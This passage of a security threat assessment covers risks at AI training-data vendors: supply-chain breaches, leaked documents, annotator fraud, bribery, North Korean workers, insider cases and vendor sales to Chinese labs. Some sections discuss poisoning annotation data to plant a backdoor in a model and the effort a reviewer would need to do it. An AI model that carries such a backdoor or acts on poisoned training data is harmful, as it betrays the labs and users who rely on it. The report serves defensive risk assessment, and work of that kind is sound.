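Criminals can also sell annotators' identities. A vendor's files may hold a person's name, Social Security number, passport scan, face and voice together. Many of these people are doctors, lawyers or bankers, whose good credit makes them attractive to fraudsters. Someone with the full set could apply for loans in a victim's name and perhaps imitate the victim in a video identity check. By June Mercor had seen no evidence of fraud using the stolen data, and it offered victims two years of credit monitoring.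 Criminals could still use the data after the monitoring ends, because victims can't change their faces.

The labs' methods may be the most valuable thing in a vendor's files, but they are also the hardest to sell. A thief has to find a few useful instructions among millions of files, and then a buyer who can use them. Few companies train large models, and one that bought stolen files would risk lawsuits. Some possible buyers can also get similar material legally, since Mercor itself has Chinese clients. That fact caused a public quarrel among vendors' founders, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

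Auctioning stolen files partly solves the thief's problem of valuing them, because the bidders can judge what they are worth. An intelligence agency could bid with little fear of a lawsuit. Criminals with no interest in AI could therefore give a state the same information as its own spying would.

### Whether anyone chose Mercor

Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the number at over 2,500. The attackers could not have picked these organisations one by one, because the malicious code went to whoever installed it. They may not have known they could enter Mercor until they received its passwords.

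Someone then decided that Mercor was worth more effort, so an assessor should rate the two stages separately. The chance of the first break-in depends largely on which software a vendor uses and how quickly it installs new versions. The intruder's next steps depend on what they find, and being small and little known protects a vendor only at this second stage. On NIST's scale, the attackers' targeting was very low at the first stage and probably moderate by the time they were copying Mercor's files.

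Attacks of this kind were frequent in 2026. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected that time. The company had strengthened its release system after March, but on 21 October that system built, signed and published another malicious version of LiteLLM (LiteLLM, 2026). Because its signature was genuine, a customer who checked the signature would still have accepted it, as SolarWinds' customers accepted the altered Orion updates.

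Using one supplier attack to launch another also seems to have become easier since the 3CX case, the first such chain its investigators had seen. TeamPCP, a cybercrime group active since 2025 according to NSFOCUS's *AI Infrastructure LiteLLM Supply Chain Poisoning Alert*, did this within five days.

### Documents that anyone could open

Getting into a vendor's files has sometimes required almost no skill. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing work for Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages in at least 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. These included instructions for improving Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and details of an xAI project to make its model better at conversation. Other files listed workers' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected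 of cheating.

There was no sign that criminals had found the documents first, and Scale turned off public sharing after the reporters asked about it. The Mercor thieves may or may not have obtained instructions like these. Anyone with a link could have read the Scale documents, which puts this route at OC1, the lowest of RAND's levels, while a group like TeamPCP fits OC3.

Business Insider also found that anyone with the link could edit some of the documents. A stranger could have changed the annotators' instructions, and they would then have unknowingly produced wrong data, although a reviewer who knew the project might have noticed. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

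### Selling access to someone else

Some criminals, whom investigators call initial access brokers, specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access, often to ransomware groups. A broker doesn't need to know what a vendor's files are worth or how to extort the vendor, and may not know what the buyer intends.

In May 2023, Feras Albashiti, a Jordanian broker, sold access to the networks of at least 50 companies to an undercover law enforcement officer for cryptocurrency. A spy could have bought the same access just as easily. Albashiti pleaded guilty in a US court in January 2026.

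Spies have used access that criminals gained. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that a Russian state group, which it calls Secret Blizzard, had used a criminal network of infected computers to reach devices connected with the Ukrainian military. The criminals mostly used the infected machines to generate cryptocurrency, while the spies installed their own tools on the few that interested them. Microsoft could not tell whether the spies had paid for the access or secretly taken over the criminals' controls.

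A similar transfer could turn an untargeted attack, like the one on LiteLLM, into a targeted one. A state that wanted a lab's plans could look through a list of 2,500 breached organisations and ask for the annotation vendors. It would not have to break in itself, and an investigator who found criminal tools might stop looking for a spy.

The buyer would have to act quickly, because access loses most of its value once the victim discovers the breach and changes its passwords. Mercor appears to have done both within a week. Extortion also warns the victim, so a criminal has to sell the access before making a demand. Copied files keep their value longer, and a criminal can sell them to several buyers. A vendor that has received a ransom demand should therefore not assume the extortionist was the only intruder.

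### Ratings

These ratings are for organised criminals attacking a large American vendor at the end of 2026. The columns mean the same as in the ratings for states.

| Goal | Capability | Intent | Targeting of vendors | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | High | Low | Low | Very likely |
| Tampering | Moderate | Moderate | Very low | Very unlikely, unless someone pays for it |

Theft has a low intent rating under NIST's definitions because these criminals will take almost any data they can sell and often announce the theft themselves. The rating does not mean that the danger is low. Theft by criminals is more likely than theft by a state because criminals have already done it, and because a vendor can become a victim without being specifically targeted.

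Tampering suits criminals badly because they usually want money within weeks, and altered data works too slowly for that. Few criminal groups are likely to have the machine learning expertise to plant a working backdoor. An extortion demand would also prompt the labs to check recent deliveries. The rating would rise if a state or competitor hired the group, since the client could supply the expertise and the money.

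A criminal could also falsely claim to have altered a delivery of annotated data. The lab would then have to check thousands of items or throw them away. Paying the criminal would not solve the problem, because the lab couldn't trust the criminal's list of what had changed. This threat is hypothetical, but a criminal could easily make it after a real theft. The vendor could disprove the claim only if it had reliable records of who had edited what.

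## Insiders, from careless annotators to planted staff

The criminals who broke into Mercor needed stolen passwords to reach its files, but an insider already has a password and an ordinary reason to open many of the same files. Large vendors have many potential insiders. Mercor alone pays about 30,000 contractors a day, according to The Star, and many of them work at home for managers they will never meet. Few will misuse their access, and most of those who do probably just want easier money. An assessor has to distinguish these people from the rare insider who wants to steal or sabotage the work.

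### What each role can read and change

The harm an insider can do depends largely on their job. This table is based on how vendors organise their projects, though individual companies will differ.

| Role | Can usually read | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Instructions for the current project, assigned tasks and any model answers to grade | Their own submissions |
| Reviewer | Many annotators' work on one project | Other people's items, by correcting, approving or rejecting them |
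| Project manager | A client's requests and feedback, and annotators' names and scores | The instructions everyone follows, and who works on the project |
| Engineer | Stored work for several clients, and records of who did what | Finished deliveries, automatic graders and sometimes the records |
| Executive | Contracts, prices and clients' plans | Whom the company serves and who gets access, but rarely individual items |

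Annotators are supposed to learn very little about a project. Vendors use code names, and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling even their colleagues, according to a 凤凰网 feature that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. But vendors don't always keep these secrets well. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the documents Scale AI left open in 2025 included at least seven confidential manuals on Google's Bard, some with Google's branding. An annotator who kept copies could have told a rival lab what Bard was bad at.

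Reviewers can alter many more items than annotators can. An annotator would need nearly 19 weeks to write 250 poisoned demonstrations, but a reviewer who is allowed to edit and spends 20 minutes on each could alter that many in just over two weeks. The reviewer is also the person most likely to catch a dishonest annotator, so the two working together would be much more dangerous than either alone.

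A project manager could do more by changing one line of the instructions that hundreds of annotators follow. But all of them would read the line, and many are experts who might question it.

An engineer can edit finished work after everyone else has stopped looking at it, and one who also controls the log of edits might be able to hide the change. Surge has so few permanent staff that some of its engineers may well have access to several labs' data. Executives can easily obtain files but would usually need help to alter the data convincingly.

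### Cheating for pay

The best-documented misuse of access at a vendor is fraud by annotators. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", Scale AI's programme to improve Bard. The programme was supposed to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Many of the spammers still got paid, according to Futurism's account of the documents.

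It is unclear how much of this reached Google. A Scale spokesman told Inc. that the company had safeguards to remove spam before delivery, and that the article contained many inaccuracies. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes both that reply and a former contributor, who said that the programme had "no authentication at the beginning". Both accounts could be true, because a company can fail to check who its workers are and still filter out most of their bad work. Plausible reasoning from a chatbot is much harder to detect than gibberish, which is easy to filter out.

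Researchers have estimated how often crowd workers use chatbots, though not at today's vendors. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. In a follow-up on another platform, they and their colleagues estimated a rate of about 30 percent, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use chatbots and making copying harder.

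These figures are a poor guide to vendors in 2026. The first experiment was small, the work paid little, and vendors now monitor their annotators. But chatbots write far better than in 2023, and many more people use them. An assessor should assume that chatbot use is common, but not apply the 30 percent figure to a particular vendor.

Monitoring has not stopped annotators from using chatbots to do their work. Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which records their computer activity and times their work to the second. One contractor, a retail expert, wrote requests meant to make a model fail. The time allowed for each request fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make them fail. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it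 sound more human.

According to the feature, every data company strictly bans this, partly because models deteriorate when they train on other models' output. Whether they do depends on how the developer trains them. Labs often train on model answers deliberately, but they choose the model and check the results. A lab that pays for human expertise and unknowingly receives a chatbot's answers can do neither, and it may also end up training on output from a competitor's model.

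Some annotators also sell or share their accounts. Someone who passes a vendor's tests can rent the verified account to a person who failed them, or who lives in a country where the vendor doesn't hire. Sellers advertise these accounts on social networks, though there seems to be no reliable count of them. The buyer may do honest and competent work, but the vendor no longer knows who is doing it and its background check covered someone else, so a spy could rent an account as easily as anyone.

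### Why fraud is not sabotage

An assessor who counted every spammer as a saboteur would conclude that thousands of people were attacking the labs, when there may be no sabotage at all. The vendor would then choose the wrong remedies, because realistic deadlines and identity checks reduce cheating but do little to stop an engineer who wants to plant a backdoor.

Cheats and saboteurs tend to leave different traces. People who cheat want to save effort, so their work is hasty and its faults vary from person to person. A saboteur needs the work to pass review and change the model in a particular direction, which takes more effort than honest work. A batch of nonsense is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than a batch of careful answers that all make the same unusual mistake. But many people using the same chatbot may repeat its mistakes, and someone who only wants to degrade a model could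 submit nonsense on purpose.

Fraud also makes sabotage harder to notice. A reviewer who sees hundreds of careless answers a week has little reason to suspect that one of them is deliberately wrong.

### Bribes

An outsider who wants a vendor's files can also pay someone who has access. The closest example comes from customer support, which companies also outsource to large numbers of modestly paid people. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the US to copy customers' data. The copied files included the details of nearly 70,000 people. The criminals demanded $20 million, and Coinbase refused to pay. Press reports traced some of the copying to an Indian office of TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also sells data annotation.

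States also pay insiders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes how two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. Abouammo managed relations with media organisations in the Middle East, so a state doesn't always need to recruit an engineer. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences. The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial.

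Annotators are probably easier to bribe than permanent staff, because their income is uncertain and they have less to lose. But most have little to sell, since an annotator mainly sees the current project, whereas the Coinbase workers could look up one customer after another. A reviewer or project manager would often be worth a much larger bribe.

### Grievances

Annotators have had many reasons to be angry. Katya's third project at Mercor was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and required her to defeat the model as well as write the grading rules. Nearly every Mercor worker in the feature described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. Chris, a television writer, read instructions with the timer off to look faster, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit. Another writer, Mimi, heard for five weeks that a project was about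 to start.

Larger cuts have affected hundreds or thousands of people at once. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which reportedly had more than 5,000 contractors, and offered many of them similar work at about $16 an hour instead of $21. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, amid a dispute about pay and conditions. That same month xAI laid off about 500 of its own annotators.

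Many annotators also suspect that they are training their replacements. Chris lost a regular job writing episodes of a television series and later found out that the company was using ChatGPT for the drafts. An award-winning documentary director told Mimi it felt like being handed a shovel and asked to dig your own grave. Secrecy makes this worse, because annotators can't find out whose model they are improving or decide whether they object to it.

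There is no well-documented public case of an annotator spoiling training data out of anger. This is only moderate evidence that it doesn't happen, because a disgruntled annotator's bad work would look like carelessness, and the vendor would probably remove the person from the project. Vendors also have no reason to publicise such a case.

There are better reasons to think deliberately bad work is uncommon. Annotators' pay depends on reviewers accepting their work, so they would lose money almost at once. Their complaints are mostly about the vendor, while the damage would fall on a client they can't identify. They also have other ways to fight back, such as suing or talking to reporters. More than 30 people described their work for the feature, despite contracts that severely limit what they may reveal.

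Angry insiders are more dangerous when they have wider access. A dismissed engineer whose password still works could delete or publish several clients' files in an evening. Annotators whose pay is cut are more likely to cheat, as the retail expert did, than to commit sabotage.

### Coercion and conviction

A government with power over an annotator's relatives could threaten the annotator, as could a criminal with embarrassing information about them. There is no well-documented case of either at a vendor. The possibility deserves more attention since the Mercor breach, because interview recordings, home addresses and identity documents would help someone choose a target. People will report fewer threats if the vendor punishes them for it, so a confidential way to report threats would probably be more useful than extra surveillance.

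Some insiders might act from conviction, for example because they oppose AI or want a model to favour a political cause, perhaps as part of an organised campaign. An annotator is tampering if they knowingly give false judgements to change the model. Someone who honestly finds one side's arguments better and labels them accordingly is not tampering, because the vendor asked for their judgement. One person could rarely give enough false labels to outweigh the honest ones on a popular subject.

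### North Korean workers

North Korea provides the best evidence that a state can place people in foreign companies in large numbers. Thousands of its programmers, many living in China or Russia, work remotely for foreign employers under stolen or borrowed identities, often those of Americans. An accomplice in the US receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the employee appears to be in the country. The government keeps most of the wages, up to 90 percent by American estimates, so the workers may have little choice.

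Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept laptops for North Korean IT workers, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme used 68 stolen American identities, placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. The employers included a large television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer.

Other accusations go beyond earning wages. In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in six years. They said some workers had stolen source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. In June 2025 prosecutors described another scheme, in which someone overseas gained access to restricted military data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. A worker who takes a job for the salary may therefore steal from the employer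 later, perhaps after the employer grows suspicious.

There is no well-documented public case of a North Korean worker at an annotation vendor. Prosecutors usually describe the employers without naming them, so one could be a vendor. The work would suit the scheme in some ways, because vendors hire remotely, quickly and in large numbers, and Mercor may interview applicants with an AI. Katya's first advertisement offered at least $45 an hour, or about $90,000 for a year of full-time work.

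But few annotators get a full year's work, and a salaried programming job offers a steadier income. North Korean workers are therefore probably more likely to be among the engineers who build training environments than among the annotators. Start-ups that build these environments already hire developers overseas, and Mercor began as a service matching foreign engineers with technology companies. A North Korean worker in such a job could tamper with the environment's software, although the cases US prosecutors have described mostly involve theft and extortion.

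The North Korean schemes depend on getting many jobs, so their failures are frequent and visible. An intelligence service trying to learn a lab's plans might need to place only one good reviewer or engineer, who could do excellent work for years and give the vendor no reason to investigate. The number of North Koreans discovered so far is evidence that false identities get through hiring checks, but not that such spies are common.

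### What insiders have done at AI companies

Four cases from AI companies show more serious misuse than anything on record at a vendor. One led to a conviction, prosecutors have yet to prove another, and the remaining two rest mainly on the companies' own statements.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It denied reports that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It then sued the intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The Chinese press suggested that the student was unhappy about the allocation of computing resources, but that motive is unproven. A few weeks after the lawsuit, a paper with the student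 as lead author won a top award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Of these cases, the one in ByteDance's account comes closest to sabotage of training. It concerns someone who could interfere with training directly, which an annotator can't do. The nearest equivalent at a vendor would be an engineer who can alter finished deliveries or automatic graders.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for another change, which told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company did not publicly name the person behind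 the May change or explain their motive, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a political act, a prank or something a manager wanted.

Neither change to Grok altered its training data. Both took effect immediately, and users noticed quickly. A vendor's project manager who changed the annotators' instructions would have similar influence over a large body of work, but the effect would appear only after a lab had trained on that work, so users couldn't report it before then.

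In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and kept those for trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the evidence did not show Ding had intended to benefit China's government, or known he would. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government connections, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

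In September Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, reports Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The ruling greatly weakens the case as evidence of spying by the Chinese state, but the case is still good evidence that an engineer may steal to advance a new career, since Ding began copying files while a Chinese start-up was courting him. He had joined Google three years earlier, so hiring checks would not have caught a plan he apparently hadn't yet made. Vendors likewise accuse departing staff of taking files to rivals.

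The OpenAI case is the least settled. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras had shown Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, near the room about six times that month, though he had no permission to use it. OpenAI added a camera inside the room, which allegedly recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device, which made the police's work easier.

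Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customers' data. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

The alleged connection with Saudi Arabia remains unproven. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors first kept Alfozan in jail partly by citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In November the judge who had ordered him held agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence's motion, which said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence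 that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They then asked another judge to return him to custody, citing extensive communications with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Those communications may be a reason to fear he will flee, but they don't establish whom he was working for.

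If the allegation is true, an engineer with legitimate access to OpenAI's offices still wanted to hear executives' private conversations. At a vendor, many such conversations happen in video calls and chat channels, where an invited participant could keep a copy without hiding any equipment.

### Ratings

These ratings apply to a large American vendor over the next few years. Capability uses NIST's scale and covers both the person's skill and what the role allows. The other columns give the chance that at least one person in the role will do each thing, not the chance that a particular person will.

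| Role | Capability | Fraud for pay | Theft | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Low | Almost certain | Likely | Possible, usually minor |
| Reviewer | Moderate | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Project manager | Moderate | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Engineer | High | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely, but the most damaging |
| Executive | High | Unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely |

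The table leaves out NIST's targeting scale because insiders already have access to the company. Most insiders who steal would rate moderate on intent, and someone who hopes to ruin a model would rate higher.

The annotator ratings are high largely because there are so many annotators. If one in 10,000 tried to steal a client's instructions each year, a vendor with 30,000 annotators could expect about three attempts a year. The same rate among 50 engineers would mean one attempt every 200 years. Each engineer may well be more likely to try than each annotator, though, because engineers have more to steal and outsiders will pay them more.

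At an environment start-up with fewer than 20 employees, one person may be the engineer, reviewer and project manager. Such a small company is less likely to employ a thief or saboteur, but a single one could read or change almost everything it sells.

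## Competitors, owners and customers who are rivals

A competitor that owns part of a vendor, or buys from it, may learn a great deal without breaking the vendor's rules, whereas an insider usually has to break them to help a competitor. Labs had to take the possibility of ownership by a competitor seriously in June 2025, when Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI while Scale was working for several of Meta's rivals.

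### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the vendor at $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join a new Meta team working on superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reports that Wang kept a seat on Scale's board and told staff that a few of them would also move to Meta. Scale was to remain an independent business with closer commercial ties to Meta. Meta's stake reportedly carried no votes.

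Google, Scale's largest customer, had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with the company that year, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue by the lower published figure. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave and was already talking to other vendors about the work. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back.

OpenAI also left, but its reasons are less clear. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. She expected more acquisitions and thought labs would slow innovation if they shut each other out. Within a week, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports the spokesperson as saying that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's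 data, and that OpenAI was already winding the work down before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Forbes had reported the same thing earlier, which makes the explanation believable. Google's reported plan is therefore much better evidence of how labs react to a rival's stake.

The clients feared that Meta would see their plans. Scale knew what Google was ordering, how it wanted answers graded and where its models were weak. Scale assured clients that Meta would get none of their data, but such a promise mainly protects files. Wang had run the company for years and would still remember what its customers wanted, as would any employees who moved to Meta. The promise also depended on Scale's control over its own documents, and that same month reporters found files about its work for Google and xAI that anyone with the link could open.

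Nobody publicly accused Meta or Scale of tampering with a client's data, and there is no public evidence that Meta received any client's files. The labs still had good reason to move their orders to another vendor without waiting for such evidence, because switching after Meta had seen their plans would not undo the disclosure.

Soon afterwards, in July 2025, Scale dismissed about 200 employees, or 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Management said the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, so the lost customers were probably not the only reason for the cuts. By December 2026 Scale was promoting its work for the US military. If Futurum Group's revenue estimate of $1.13 billion is accurate, Scale has probably replaced much of the business it lost.

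Other vendors benefited. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor gained work as labs left Scale. Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* presents the deal as an enormous opportunity for Surge, which has no outside investors. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

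Meta used Mercor as well as Scale. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Musen, the large Mercor project that ended in November 2025, was for Meta. Mercor also worked for OpenAI, so Meta was trusting a vendor it shared with a rival, much as OpenAI had once trusted Scale while Scale was working for Meta.

### How information passes between clients

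A vendor can have conflicts of interest even without investment from a customer's rival, because most large vendors, including Surge and Mercor, work for several competing labs. 茄子 reports that Mercor's customers also include Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, two younger labs trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

Information can move from one client to another without anyone stealing it. Suppose a lab rejects a set of accounting tasks because the grader rewards neat formatting more than correct figures. The vendor's project manager fixes the grader and remembers the lesson when a second lab orders accounting tasks a month later. The second lab gets better data partly because the first lab caught the mistake. A contract can't easily prevent this, since the lesson is part of the manager's professional skill, and experience is one of the things clients pay for. The manager would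 clearly breach the first lab's confidence, though, by telling the second lab about the first lab's plans or handing over its grading rules.

A customer can also learn about its rivals from what a vendor offers for sale. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which found that vendors may reuse or adapt environments and offer standard datasets to several buyers. If a vendor's catalogue suddenly includes twenty environments for insurance work, a customer might guess that another lab has been ordering them. The guess could be wrong, because vendors also build products before anyone orders them.

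A lab may also supply its own vendor. Vendors use frontier models to write data and judge other models' attempts, and Dagher reports that Mercor spends more on model tokens than on its own employees. If a vendor used Claude on an order from OpenAI, part of that order would pass through a service run by Anthropic. Contracts with business customers usually restrict what a model's developer may do with the text it receives, and there is no public case of a lab spying on a competitor this way. Still, a client should ask which models a vendor uses and on what terms.

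Some Chinese vendors have more obvious conflicts. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a feature on China's data market, describes vendors that sell the same material to several labs. It also describes companies that publish tests for ranking models and sell labs practice material from the same source as the test questions. A high score may then show only that a lab bought the practice material. The feature adds that a 5 million yuan order (about $740,000) can pass through so many subcontractors that the final price is 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The client may not know who has seen its instructions or who else those people work for.

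### American vendors with Chinese customers

The most disputed customers are Chinese labs. Forbes's August 2026 estimate of $500 million a year covers the six largest and includes all kinds of data work, not just training environments. Reports based on its investigation named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors. ChinaTalk published its own investigation on 11 November and named nine companies, but cautioned that the work and the evidence varied among them.

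| Vendor | Reported dealings with Chinese labs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026; software engineering environments for Alibaba | Strong on having Chinese clients, which its chief executive confirms; moderate on the Alibaba sale |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Moderate, from one news investigation |
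| Surge | Environments for Moonshot and Z.AI | Moderate; Kourabi and Patel say they believe it |
| Turing | Named by both Forbes and ChinaTalk | Moderate, but no amount is public |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible | Named by ChinaTalk | Varies, and some may not have sold environments |

The $500 million figure is hard to reconcile with the known amounts for individual vendors. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue was probably $6 million or $7 million, or around $25 million a year. Subtracting that and AfterQuery's $50 million leaves more than $400 million for all other vendors. Surge is large enough to account for much of that, but nobody has published its revenue from China. 虎嗅's feature puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. That budget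 may exclude simpler labelling or purchases abroad, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. Chinese labs appear to spend at least tens of millions of dollars with American vendors, and possibly hundreds of millions.

The purchases may help Chinese labs more than the sums suggest. Kourabi and Patel think access to Surge's environments played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.AI's GLM-4.6. Mercor provides a more direct measurement in a guide it published in September. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. The guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba, and Mercor could have obtained the model without one if its weights were public. Mercor is also reporting on its own product. Even so, a gain that large from fewer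 than 2,000 tasks helps explain why labs buy them.

Demand in China seems to be growing. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found largely separate annotation industries in China and the United States, with Chinese companies mostly keeping the work in-house or sending it to smaller inland cities. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (Z Finance, 2026) reported that ByteDance had switched from relying on its own data to buying large amounts from outside, and had put a new company-level department in charge. One reason was a policy of not distilling other companies' models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as customers, and that Australia's Appen also increasingly serves Chinese labs.

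These sales are generally legal. The US Justice Department restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China, but Dagher points out that its rule expressly excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets. The rule would therefore not cover most demonstrations, rubrics and environments.

### The argument over those sales

Dagher makes the fullest case for stopping sales to Chinese developers. American vendors have built their skill through years of orders and corrections from American labs, so a Chinese customer benefits from experience that those labs helped to pay for. Making the data also takes a lot of computing power, because vendors run frontier models to produce and check it. A Chinese lab that buys the finished data can use its own scarce chips for something else. Dagher would ban sales to listed Chinese developers and make vendors establish who owns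 any other customer and what the data is for. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than a ban on using American chatbots, because each vendor has only a handful of large customers, and its thousands of contractors could report violations.

Congressman Michael McCaul objects to vendors helping companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, and wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, mentions small contracts between Surge and the US Army and Air Force, and a government contract that Mercor reportedly won in July. None of the four vendors McCaul criticised responded to the New York Post's questions, according to King.

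In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China recommended that Congress examine the sales, according to Fenkell of Scale AI. This is milder than the ban Dagher wants, and it gives vendors a chance to explain what they sell.

The vendors' best reply is that China is a small part of their business. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times, similarly presents one vendor's 2 percent as a sign of Washington's anxiety. But even a small share of a vendor's revenue can buy something important to the customer. A better argument against a ban is that Chinese labs could turn to Appen or their own country's vendors, or copy more answers from American models. Dagher himself cites some support for the last possibility, a finding that Chinese labs harvest those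 answers partly because their domestic data industry is immature. ByteDance's policy also suggests that buying data can be an alternative to distillation. Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China, but thinks raising the cost is better than having no rule.

Куликова, retelling a Forbes report, describes a public quarrel in December between Mercor and Micro1, a smaller vendor led by Ali Ansari. Founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it has such clients but said they bring in less than 1 percent of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

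Foody's figure and the earlier 2 percent could both be right even if Mercor sells as much to China as before, so it is unclear whether the company has reduced its Chinese business. Mercor told investors that it expected annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. One percent of that would be $28 million, slightly more than 2 percent of its annualized second-quarter revenue.

Both critics compete with Mercor. Scale has a policy of not selling to Chinese labs and says it has turned down revenue because of it, so it would gain if the US government or American labs required every vendor to do the same. Micro1 had another reason for hostility. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that in February Mercor sent Micro1 employees unsolicited job offers with signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million. The critics may still be right, and Dagher and the House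 committees don't compete with Mercor, but an assessor should look for evidence from someone with less to gain.

There is good evidence that American vendors sell data to Chinese labs, and Foody accepts this. A separate accusation is that vendors have given Chinese labs OpenAI's or Anthropic's confidential data, which would be a breach of trust and probably of contract. There is no public evidence of this. The same experts could write new tasks that resemble an American client's without copying them. An investigator would have to compare the files, and could start with unusual wording or mistakes that appear in both.

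### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor
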